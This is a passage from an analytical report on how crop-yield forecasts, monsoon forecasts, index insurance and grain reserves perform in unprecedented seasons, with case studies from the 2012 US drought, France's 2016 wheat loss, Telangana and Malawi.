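| Lasso trained on 2012 itself | 0.79 | 19.0 | – | – |

The tree-based models did badly, as one would expect of models that can't extrapolate. A version of lasso designed for extremes, which puts extra weight on large errors, did badly too, scoring only 0.05.

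Lasso and VITA had about the same R² in the 2012 drought as in 2013, a normal year, but their errors were about a third larger in the drought. Yields varied more between counties in 2012, with a standard deviation of about 41 bushels compared with 31 in 2013, so the same R² corresponded to larger errors. For anyone who buys or insures grain by the bushel, the size of the errors is the more useful measure.

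VITA's average prediction was only about 4 bushels from the true average, and lasso's was about 3, so nearly all of their error came from mispredicting how yields differed between counties. In a year when yields fell by about 40 bushels, this was a good result for a grain buyer interested in the whole region, but much less useful for a single county.

### What the models already knew

Gupta and colleagues gave the models the weather observed in 2012, up to 6 November. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts a harvest from known weather, and does not test whether the drought could be forecast. Gupta and colleagues cite an evaluation by DeAngelis and colleagues, in which weather models had little skill at forecasting the lack of rain in the spring and early summer of 2012.

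The last row of the table helps explain the remaining error. Gupta and colleagues trained a lasso model on four-fifths of the 2012 counties and tested it on the rest. It had the same kinds of input as the lasso model trained on earlier years, but its error was 40% smaller. So the inputs contained much of the information needed, and the historical model had learned a relation between weather and yield that didn't fit 2012 very well. The comparison probably overstates both points, because the test counties had neighbours in the training data with similar soils and weather.

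A few harvest results from the drought year also improved predictions. Gupta and colleagues added between 5 and 30 randomly chosen counties from 2012 to a lasso model's training data and gave them extra weight. The model did best with 20 counties, and improved as their weight increased. Gupta and colleagues plot this gain but don't state its size. Choosing the 20 counties to cover the full range of air dryness worked less well than choosing at random, which suggests that dry air alone didn't determine the losses. They acknowledge that finding the best number of counties required harvest results a forecaster wouldn't yet have.

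The researchers also tried to prepare a model for 2012 by emphasising past extreme years. With TrAdaBoost.R2, a method that reweights old data to resemble new conditions, this lowered R² from 0.40 to 0.37 when the model used all the weather measures, but raised it to 0.49 when the model used only the two measures of atmospheric dryness. One of the four emphasised years was 1993. The researchers treated it as a drought year, but the Midwest's main problem that year was flooding, and low yields from waterlogged fields are a poor guide to how drought affects crops.

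### The sign of the bias

The paper reports an average error (bias) of +19.3 bushels for random forest and defines error as actual yield minus prediction. That would mean random forest predicted an even worse harvest than the real one. A model trained mostly on good years would usually predict too much, so the direction of the error is unclear.

The 2013 figures are odd in the same way. Lasso, TrAdaBoost.R2 and VITA all have a negative bias for that year, which by the paper's definition means their predictions were too high. But their inputs included recent yields, and the failed 2012 harvest should have lowered the predictions. The figures for both years would make more sense with the signs reversed.

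The definition could still be right. Earlier droughts, such as that of 1988, happened when farms produced less in any weather, so a model that matched 2012 to those years could have predicted too small a harvest. A planner would need to know whether the forecasts were too low or too high before correcting them, because a correction in the wrong direction would double the bias.

### VITA in other extreme years

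VITA's developers tested it on the five years between 2000 and 2018 in which maize yields differed most from their recent average, relative to their usual variation. For each test year, they trained it on yields from the previous 15 years.

| Year | Yield relative to previous five years | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | −6% | 0.72 |
| 2004 | +21% | 0.76 |
| 2009 | +12% | 0.87 |
| 2012 | −27% | 0.48 |
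| 2014 | +22% | 0.82 |

Hasan and colleagues report an average R² of 0.73 for these extreme years, far above the 0.23 of a simple regression modelled on official US methods. But three of the five were bumper years, and VITA's lowest score, 0.48, came in the only year with a severe loss. The other four years average 0.79. For a planner worried about drought, the 0.48 is more relevant than the overall average. The paper's two main tests also overlap, because 2014 counts both as an extreme year and as one of the "standard" years from 2014 to 2018.

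VITA's first stage of training used weather data from across the Americas from 1984 to 2022, which include the 2012 drought and ten later years that a forecaster in 2012 could not have had. The data contain no yields, so VITA couldn't have learned the 2012 harvest from them. But the drought's weather may not have been new to the model, which makes 2012 a weaker test of unfamiliar conditions than it seems.

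Hasan and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the first stage without any weather data from the continental United States. Averaged over 27 combinations of training settings, VITA's R² for maize in the extreme years was 0.47 without the first stage, 0.63 when the first stage used only foreign weather data, and 0.70 when it used all the weather data. They conclude that VITA learns universal relationships between weather and farming.

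VITA's best combination in each group scored 0.67 with no first stage, 0.66 with foreign weather and 0.73 with all the weather. Foreign weather therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing training runs that went badly wrong. Adding American weather improved the best score, but it is unclear from these results whether it helped because it resembled Corn Belt weather in general or because it included the test years. Running the first stage only on weather from before each test year would settle this.

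VITA also predicted yields fairly well with less of the season's weather data. When Hasan and colleagues withheld everything after the end of July, its average R² in extreme years fell from 0.73 to 0.69 for maize and from 0.72 to 0.56 for soybeans. The drop was larger for soybeans because they fill their pods in August and depend heavily on that month's weather. A forecaster using VITA in late July would therefore still face a lot of uncertainty about soybeans.

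### Applying a model in another region

A model might learn how maize responds to drought from a region that has already had one. Chakravarty tested such transfer between seven American farming regions with data from 2017 to 2022. One model, GNN-RNN, combines each county's weather history with information from neighbouring counties. After training on earlier years in the Heartland, the core of the Corn Belt, it predicted the Heartland's 2022 maize yields with an error of 22.7 bushels per acre. Its error in the Prairie Gateway, a drier region to the south-west, was 56.2 bushels.

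Training on the Prairie Gateway's own data reduced the error only to 42.9 bushels. Chakravarty attributes the difficulty partly to the dry climate and partly to irrigation, which the inputs omit. An irrigated field and an unirrigated one can have identical weather and very different harvests, so more weather data wouldn't help a model predict the difference. Sparse yield reports and weak satellite signals of crop stress may also have contributed.

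Chakravarty's study has only six years of data, so it is better evidence of how models perform in unfamiliar places than in unprecedented seasons. GNN-RNN was the better of the two models tested across regions. The other, MMST-ViT, also used satellite images but often did much worse outside the region it had trained on.

### Forecasts issued before the harvest

Official forecasters have to predict yields without knowing the rest of the season's weather. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes monthly yield forecasts based on crop simulations, statistics, satellite data and analysts' judgment. *In-season performance of European Union wheat forecasts during extreme impacts* (van der Velde, Baruth and colleagues, 2018) checked the Centre's wheat forecasts for 25 countries between 1993 and 2013. By July, the forecasts were within about 2% in years with median yields, but they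 were about 10% too high in each country's worst year and about 8% too low in its best.

Any imperfect forecast would show some of that pattern, because choosing the worst harvests afterwards tends to select years when the forecast was too high. Accuracy also depended on the cause of the loss. The system anticipated drought losses about two months ahead because its crop simulations track water shortage well. Losses from too much rain were harder to foresee, since a storm can flatten a healthy crop just before harvest.

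In 2003, heat and drought reduced the wheat harvest in France and Germany by 8.1 million tonnes compared with the previous five years, and the June forecasts understated the loss by only 10%. In 2012, heat damaged the wheat crop in Austria and the Czech Republic, heavy rain damaged it in Britain and Ireland, and the June forecasts understated the four countries' combined loss by 78%.

### France's wheat harvest of 2016

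The worst failure of these forecasts came in France in 2016. Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues (2018), in *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss*, studied the 27 departments that grow about two-thirds of French wheat. Yields there fell 27.7% below their long-term trend, compared with the previous record loss of about 16% in the 1976 drought. Just before the harvest, forecasters still expected 7.23 tonnes per hectare, which was close to the previous five-year average and about 2 tonnes per hectare too high.

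The season combined a very warm late autumn with a very wet spring. Wheat needs cold to develop normally, but November and December 2015 had far fewer cold days than usual. May 2016 was the wettest May since at least 1959, and June had record low sunshine. Total spring rainfall had been similar in 1983, 2000 and 2012, but never after such a warm autumn, so the combination was further outside the record than most of its parts, as with Dubai's storm.

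Regional experts saw some of the warning signs and worried late in the season about waterlogged soils and leaf diseases. But the crop had looked lush at the end of winter, and Ben-Ari and colleagues suggest that forecasters trusted fungicides to control the diseases. If so, the forecasters noticed a cause of the loss but underestimated its effect.

*Challenges and opportunities in remote sensing-based crop monitoring*, a 2022 review, attributes the poor forecasts mainly to yield models that were inaccurate in conditions that had rarely occurred before. This explanation is consistent with the unusual weather, but the models may also have lacked information about disease. Weather data can partly substitute for disease data, because wet leaves encourage fungi, but only if a model has learned the connection. A forecaster would learn more from inspecting the fields.

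Ben-Ari and colleagues later built a model that could account for the loss. One of its inputs is the number of December days with a maximum temperature between 0 and 10 °C. With 20 such days and average rain the following spring, the estimated chance of a loss above 10% is 12%. With 10 such days, the chance rises to 20% if spring rain is average and to 51% if spring is much wetter than average. A model that added the effects of autumn and spring separately would miss this interaction.

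When Ben-Ari and colleagues fitted the model without the 2016 yields, it still gave a strong warning for that year. But they had chosen its inputs using data that included 2016, and a forecaster at the time would have had less reason to look at December temperatures. The probabilities are also inconsistent. Separate versions of the model gave a 46% chance of a loss above 10% and a 71% chance of a loss above 15%, although every loss above 15% is also above 10%. Because the data include so few large losses, planners should treat these figures as a warning, not as exact odds.

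In climate models, the chance of such a warm December rises from about 2% a year in the 1950s to 6% by the time of the study, and to about 12% by the end of the century even with little further warming. The projections show no comparable trend in spring rain.

### Sierra Leone's rice harvest of 2018

The weather in France contained clues to the loss, but Fofanah (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?*, describes a collapse in Sierra Leone's rice yields that the weather didn't explain. His best model, which used boosted trees, predicted national yields from rainfall and temperature. For 2018 it predicted 1,391 kg per hectare, but the recorded yield was 786. Repeating the previous year's yield would have given about 1,150.

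Fofanah blames the 2018 loss on disorganisation after the Ebola epidemic, poorer access to fertiliser and a fall in the area harvested. This is plausible, since 2018 had no rainfall anomaly large enough to explain the loss. But he didn't test it by adding fertiliser data to the model, and a smaller harvested area doesn't in itself reduce the yield per hectare. The recorded yield doubled to 1,574 kg per hectare in 2019, and only 14 of the 25 annual rice yields in his data are official figures, so the loss may instead be an error in the statistics.

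Adding the missing causes to the model might not have been enough. The lowest yields in the training data were around 1,000 kg per hectare, and a tree-based model would have struggled to predict 786 kg per hectare whatever its inputs. A forecaster would have needed fertiliser data and a model that could extrapolate from them to yields below the training range.

Over the seven test years from 2018 to 2024, the model's typical error was 284 kg per hectare, compared with 428 for repeating the previous year's yield. The model was more useful in the six years after 2018, with a typical error of 182 compared with 438. Rain in May and June was the most important input, so a ministry could get much of the warning by early July. However, seven test years are very few, and rice yields reached record levels from 2020 to 2022 despite below-average rain.

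A yield model can also easily look better than it is. An earlier version of Fofanah's model had an R² of 0.96, partly because its inputs included the same year's total cereal yield, and rice makes up about nine-tenths of the country's cereals. The high score disappeared once he removed such inputs and made the model predict each year from earlier ones.

### Crop models built on plant physiology

Process-based crop models simulate how plants grow, use water and form grain, which in principle gives them an advantage in unprecedented seasons. For example, a model that correctly represents how heat damages pollen could predict the effect of a heatwave hotter than any on record.

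Crop-yield models often underestimate the damage in unprecedented seasons. Schewe, Gosling and colleagues (2019) report this problem in *State-of-the-art global models underestimate impacts from climate extremes*. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production*, a 2024 review of research on Africa, likewise reports that most crop models systematically underestimate how strongly yields respond to heat and drought. The review describes a modified version of the CropSyst model that represents extreme heat and drought explicitly. Compared with the original version, it suggests that heat and drought reduce maize yields in South Africa by a further 8% to 21%. However, this comparison doesn't establish which version is closer to real harvests.

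The European forecasts seem to conflict with this, because their crop simulations gave good warning of drought losses. One likely reason is that the Joint Research Centre fits a statistical relation between the simulations and past harvests instead of using the simulated yield directly. This can correct a simulated response that is consistently too weak, but the correction is also an extrapolation when a harvest falls outside the range of past ones.

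Process-based models can also omit causes of crop loss. The African review lists waterlogging, late harvesting and the loss of fertiliser from soaked soil among the effects that these models don't fully capture. A model that treats rain mainly as relief from drought could predict a good harvest after a spring as wet as France's in 2016.

It is therefore hard to say which kind of model does better in an unprecedented season. Gupta and colleagues did not test a process-based model on the 2012 drought, and Chakravarty lists the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of his study. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same weather and the same earlier harvests.

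### Hybrid crop models

The simplest hybrid crop models pass the output of a crop simulation to a learned model as an extra input. Gupta and colleagues cite Shahhosseini and colleagues, who found that this can improve yield predictions in the Corn Belt.

Miranda, Charfuelan and Dengel (2025), in *Exploring Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Crop Yield Loss Forecasting*, instead built a standard equation into a neural network:

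share of yield lost = K × (1 − actual water use / maximum water use)

K measures the crop's sensitivity to water shortage. If a crop with a K of 0.8 gets 60% of the water it could use, it loses 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, of its potential yield. Researchers have measured K for many crops, but their measurements often differ, and K changes as the plant grows. The network therefore estimates K and actual water use from satellite images and weather, while a conventional simulation supplies the maximum water use.

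On Swiss cereal fields harvested from 2017 to 2021, the hybrid reached an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary neural network given the same data and 0.78 for a transformer, a more elaborate kind of neural network. The simulation alone scored −6.92, so its squared error was almost eight times that of predicting the average for every location. The simulation was at a disadvantage because it used weather data at 30 km resolution to predict yields in 10-metre squares.

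The equation made the hybrid's predictions easier to interpret but not clearly more accurate. Most of the accuracy came from observing the crop, as the hybrid scored 0.75 with satellite images alone and 0.46 with weather alone. Satellite images could also reveal damage whose cause is missing from the inputs, if the damage is visible from above before the harvest.

Miranda and colleagues tested the hybrid by repeatedly holding back parts of the same five years of data, so the test doesn't show how the hybrid would perform in a season worse than any of those five. They recommend testing it on larger datasets with a wider range of yield-limiting conditions. Wet years would be especially informative, because the equation describes losses from too little water. In a season like France's in 2016, the network could represent damage from disease and waterlogging only as drought damage.

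## Whether forecasts, insurance and reserves protect farms in unprecedented seasons

Even an accurate harvest forecast may come too late for the grower to use. Whether a farm survives an unprecedented season therefore depends on how early a warning comes and what the farm can fall back on without one.

### Decisions through the season

*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) studies farmers in Telangana, a southern Indian state that gets about 80% of its rain from the monsoon. The monsoon arrives in early to mid-June on average. The table shows roughly what a farmer can still do if the rains stop in mid-July, soon after sowing.

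| Decision | Usual time | What a farmer can still do in mid-July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land, crop and seed | May to June | Change plans for any unsown fields |
| Sowing date | June to July | Sow again, with spare seed of a quick-growing crop |
| Fertiliser and labour | June to September | Hold back the remaining spending |
| Irrigation | July to October | Water the most valuable field, if the well has water |
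| Harvest | October to November | Cut a failing crop early for fodder |
| Sale and relief | From November | Store or sell grain, find other work, seek aid |

Farmers make their biggest choices before the rain starts. Amir Jina, one of the trial's economists, told the University of Chicago that after that, it can be too late to change crops, plant more land or skip the season for a job in the city.

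When the rains are late, farmers have longer to choose their seed. Down To Earth's *When El Niño stops being a probability* describes a village in Marathwada, a drought-prone part of western India, during the delayed monsoon of 2026. One farmer had only ploughed. Another planned to replace soybean with a quick-growing cotton variety because an advice app had warned of a dry spell when soybean would be flowering. This is evidence that a warning can change a farmer's decision, but not that the change helped, because the article's writer was promoting the app and the cotton had not yet been harvested.

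### The Telangana trial

In 2022 Burlig and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. In 100 villages they offered farmers a forecast of the monsoon's arrival, in 50 they offered an insurance policy, and they used the other 100 for comparison. About 1,200 farmers took part. The forecast, produced by the Potsdam Institute, came at least a month before the rains. Farmers were told that it had been within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years.

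Before giving out the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans across periods of about two weeks to show when they thought the monsoon might arrive. Some farmers expected it four weeks earlier than others. An early monsoon is usually better because it gives crops a longer season. In Indian data from 1997 to 2022, a delay of about a week and a half lowered rice yields by 1% to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6% to 4.3%.

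The forecast was for an average monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early one and good news for those who had expected a late one. It reduced the average error in farmers' expectations by 26%. The table compares farmers in forecast villages with farmers in comparison villages who had similar initial expectations.

| Original expectation | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Farm profit |
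| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early monsoon | −22% | −9% | −$401 |
| Average monsoon | −3% | −4% | −$119 |
| Late monsoon | +21% | +31% | −$65 |

The early and late groups clearly responded differently in land and spending. Farmers who had expected a late monsoon also became 17 percentage points more likely to plant a cash crop. None of the profit figures differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

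Heavy floods in early July are one reason the extra spending didn't bring extra profit. The forecast correctly predicted when the monsoon would arrive, but it didn't cover the floods a few weeks later. Farmers who had planted more because of the forecast had more to lose. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, the late group's harvest was 57% larger than in the comparison villages. Burlig and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Flood exposure was similar in forecast and comparison villages, but farmers who planted more land were more likely to lose some of their crop, so excluding everyone with losses could distort the result.

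Across all farmers, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7%, though this result is only just statistically significant. It's unclear how farmers paid for the extra food, since estimated farm profits fell in every group. The trial is good evidence that farmers act on a forecast they trust, but weaker evidence that they end up better off. The monsoon's timing that year was ordinary, so the trial didn't test whether forecasts help when the timing is unprecedented.

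### Forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. To choose the models, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on past monsoons (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were around two days smaller than those from always predicting the average historical onset date. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most did no better than the average date. The programme used ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks.

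Farmers need to know when continuous rain will start, because seedlings that sprout after an early shower can die in the dry spell that follows. A common farming definition of the monsoon's onset is the first five-day wet spell with no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. Forecasting such an onset 15 days ahead would take a 45-day rain forecast, which current AI models cannot provide. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, used historical records to account for the days beyond the forecast. Their system gives more weight to a forecast wet spell at times of year when rain has usually continued after such spells.

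It also updates the historical odds of monsoon onset as the season goes on. In one region, the monsoon has begun in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. If it hasn't begun by 26 June, the earlier dates are ruled out and the chance for the next week rises to 42%. (Dividing 9% by 42% implies that about 21% of past onsets came after that date.) Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast should beat these updated odds before anyone sends it to farmers, because farmers already know whether it has rained. NeuralGCM's unadjusted probabilities did not beat them.

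The combined forecast beat the updated odds in tests on 2000–2024. Its Brier score was about 15% better one week ahead and slightly better four weeks ahead. However, many of those years were in the AI models' training data. In tests on 1965–1978, which neither model was trained on, the advantage was smaller and extended only three weeks ahead. Poorer weather observations before satellites may explain some of that drop.

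The 2025 season was a harder test because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for nearly three weeks. Farmers further north who judged by the early start would have expected rain too soon. AIFS and NeuralGCM forecasts based on the weather of 20 May included both the early rain and the long pause. The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than that of fixed historical odds, which did unusually badly that year. Masiwal and colleagues don't describe the season as unprecedented, although it was strange.

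These scores measure the forecast, not its effect on farms. Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helped lead the project, told the University of Chicago that such forecasts probably generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spends. The researchers had not yet surveyed farmers to find out how many had read the messages or acted on them.

Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits can't show whether a forecast was worth having. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed after a warning may give up some yield for safety, so a forecast can be useful even if profits fall. They would check whether farmers change their decisions. But that test works only if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are right, because farmers also change their decisions in response to a wrong forecast issued with high confidence.

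### The 2026 season

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched its own AI monsoon forecast in May 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). According to Outlook Business, the forecast gives weekly probabilities for each block (a subdivision of a district) up to four weeks ahead, with a typical error of about four days. The government gave that error figure at the launch, before it could be checked against the new season.

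On 15 May, IMD predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, on India's southern tip, by 26 May, five days earlier than usual (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, 2026). It arrived about nine days after the predicted date, five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). The rains then stalled on their way inland, and Down To Earth reports a national rainfall deficit of around 38%.

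The Kerala error is weak evidence about the accuracy of the block forecasts, because the monsoon's arrival in Kerala has little correlation with its arrival in the rest of the country. A fair evaluation would compare each block's forecast with local rain gauges.

### The cost of a confident wrong forecast

J-PAL, a network of researchers who study poverty, explains that a farmer who expects an early monsoon may plant more land and costlier crops, then lose the investment if the rain is late. A farmer who expects late rain may plant too little to benefit fully from a good season.

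Sowing too early can cost far more than sowing too late. Suppose sowing now earns 600 per hectare if the rain continues, and loses 200 if a dry spell kills the seedlings. Waiting two weeks earns 450 either way. Sowing now is better on average only if the chance of continuous rain is above 650/800, or about 81%. If a forecast puts the chance at 90% when it is really 70%, a farmer who follows it sows now and averages 360, 90 less than waiting would earn. In the three seasons out of ten when the dry spell comes, the farmer ends up 650 worse off than a neighbour who waited.

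The AI models in Masiwal and colleagues' tests were often overconfident in this way, and onset usually happened less often than they predicted. The combined forecast corrected this for past seasons, but nobody can check whether the correction would work in a season unlike any on record.

The Telangana trial can't show how a wrong forecast affects farmers, because the forecast was right that year. It had missed by more than a week in 13 of the previous 50 years, or 26%. If every correct forecast raised food consumption by 7%, a wrong one would have to lower it by about 20% to cancel the gain (0.74 × 7 ≈ 0.26 × 20). A drop that large seems unlikely when the rains are ten days late, but quite possible when a farmer loses the whole crop.

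A shared forecast can also make mistakes more widespread. When farmers' expectations differ by four weeks, some are wrong every year, but rarely all. If millions trust the same forecast and it is wrong, many may sow too early at once. Sending probabilities reduces this danger, because a farmer with no savings can wait for better odds than a neighbour with a salary would need.

### Index insurance and basis risk

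Insurance could cover some of the losses that a forecast doesn't prevent. Index insurance pays when a measured quantity, such as rainfall at a gauge, crosses a set level, regardless of how much a farmer has lost, so the insurer doesn't have to inspect thousands of small fields and a farmer can't get a bigger payout by neglecting the crop.

The policy in the Telangana trial paid a small amount if the monsoon was 15 to 19 days late, more if it was 20 to 29 days late, and about $190 if it was at least 30 days late. The maximum payout was about a fifth of an average farmer's crop revenue.

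Basis risk is the risk that the payout doesn't match the loss. There was roughly one rain gauge for every ten villages, so a farm could stay dry while its gauge recorded rain. The policy also covered only late rain, so a farmer who lost a crop to the July floods got no payout. The insurance may have increased some flood losses, because it led farmers who expected an early or average monsoon to invest more.

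Basis risk can also make a farm's worst year worse. Suppose drought costs a farm 1,000 in one year out of ten. A policy with an annual premium of 130 also pays 1,000 in one year out of ten, but only 60% of droughts trigger it. The policy cuts the chance of an uncompensated drought from 10% a year to 4%, but in such a year the farm loses 1,130 instead of 1,000 because it has also paid the premium. A farmer who chose only by comparing worst cases would refuse the policy.

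### Malawi's drought insurance in 2015–16

Governments can buy index insurance too. African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, sells it through an insurance company. ARC's software, Africa RiskView, uses rainfall to estimate how many people a drought has affected. Each government adapts the software to its own country, chooses how much cover to buy, and must already have a plan for spending a payout.

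Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance in the 2015–16 season, according to climatechange.ie's *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. A severe drought followed, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. But the insurance model estimated that the drought had affected only about 20,000 people, too few to trigger a payout. Malawi's own assessment found that 6.5 million people were short of food, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*.

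Checks on the ground found that the model's main error was assuming that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when most had switched to varieties that take 90 days. African Risk Capacity says the season's rainfall pattern was particularly bad for the faster-maturing maize, and VOA reports that the slower-maturing maize survived.

Quick-maturing maize can suffer more in a drought than slower varieties because maize is most sensitive to dry weather around flowering, and quick varieties flower earlier. A two-week dry spell that starts six weeks after sowing can hit a 90-day crop in flower, while a 130-day crop is still growing leaves and has time to recover. If the rains end early, the quick variety is usually safer.

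When ARC changed only the type of maize in the model, the estimate rose from 20,000 people to 2 million, which triggered a payout. According to KfW, the German development bank, ARC announced the $8.1 million payout on 14 November 2016. This was about seven months after Malawi declared the emergency. The payout came to roughly $1.25 for each of the 6.5 million people in need.

In *The wrong model for resilience*, the charity ActionAid called the policy a failure and blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process. ARC rejected these findings, saying that it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model and that the corrected model gave a reasonable picture of conditions on the ground. However, 2 million is still less than a third of the national figure. Some of that gap may reflect causes of hunger other than the season's rain, such as high food prices.

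This was concept shift, like the denser sowing of American maize. A survey of what farmers were sowing could have detected it before the policy began.

### Protection that needs no forecast

A farm that had grown both kinds of maize in 2015–16 could have saved part of its harvest without anyone predicting the dry spell. Planting a mix costs money in ordinary years if one crop usually earns more, as maize did in the maize-and-sorghum example. It also helps little against a flood that destroys every crop in the field.

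Stored grain helps after any kind of crop failure, so it has no basis risk. Suppose a family keeps a tonne of grain worth 200, and spoilage and the money tied up cost 40 a year. If the harvest fails once in ten years and the price of grain then rises to 600, the store saves the family 400 each time, or 40 a year on average. These savings cover the cost of storage, and the family has food in its worst year. But if the harvest fails two years running, the family has no stored grain left for the second.

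Cash doesn't rot, but it loses value when a family needs it to buy food. If the price of grain triples to 600 a tonne, savings that would normally buy a tonne buy only a third of that.

Burlig and colleagues' forecast raised an index of household welfare by 0.06 standard deviations. They compare this with gains of 0.02 from an emergency loan programme and 0.11 from a large irrigation scheme. The figures come from separate studies, so the ranking is rough. Forecasts are far cheaper than the other two, but irrigation can still help when a forecast is wrong, provided that the drought doesn't empty the wells and reservoirs.

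Relief agencies don't need an accurate seasonal forecast if they act on early signs of trouble, such as failed rains or rising food prices. Systems such as FEWS NET warn them of these signs. Suppose early relief costs $50 a person, while an emergency operation months later costs $120. Acting early is cheaper on average if the chance of a crisis is above 50/120, or 42%, before counting the suffering it prevents. After a false alarm, the agency can store some of the food for another year.

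Acting early is easier with a plan already in place. As El Niño developed in June 2026, India's agriculture ministry was rushing to update decade-old contingency plans for 150 to 200 high-risk districts (Shagun, 2026, *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact*). The plans cover crops, irrigation and imports, with different measures for different stages of the season.

### When whole regions lose their harvests together

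An insurance pool works best when most of its members have no claim in a given year. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% yearly chance of a drought that costs the pool $10 million, and the pool has $30 million. If the droughts are independent, the pool runs short only when four or more countries claim in the same year, which happens in about 1.3% of years. If all ten countries always have drought in the same years, the pool runs short in 10% of years and needs $100 million to pay everyone. The average yearly cost is $10 million in both cases, so an insurer that looked only at the average would miss the difference.

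A drought can hit several countries at once without hitting the whole continent. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reports that at least three other countries were also due payouts for the same drought. It adds that the payouts would probably not be enough, since Zimbabwe alone had asked for $430 million in humanitarian aid. An insurance pool that covers the whole continent is safer than a regional one, because El Niño tends to bring drought to southern Africa but extra rain to parts of East Africa.

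Trade has a similar weakness. *Southern Africa's Silent Food Crisis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Malawi's government searching the region for spare white maize, the country's staple. At the time, 1.5 million people in neighbouring Mozambique needed drought relief. Malawi could import from further away, but that takes longer and costs more for a landlocked country. Grain stored from earlier harvests avoids this problem because it was grown before the drought.

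### How farming differs from other planning

All planning systems share some of these difficulties. Planners in both Malawi and Texas needed up-to-date information about what the weather would affect, as well as about the weather.

Agricultural planners learn from their mistakes unusually slowly because there are only one or two harvests a year. Farms are also harder to direct centrally than power plants, which a grid operator can order to start. A ministry doesn't know which farmers have savings, a well or a second income, so the same advice can be right for one farmer and ruinous for another.

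A food crisis usually develops much more slowly than a blackout. The Texas grid needed power within minutes, but hunger often comes months after a failed harvest. Malawi's insurance took much of that time to pay out because nobody had checked which maize varieties farmers were growing.
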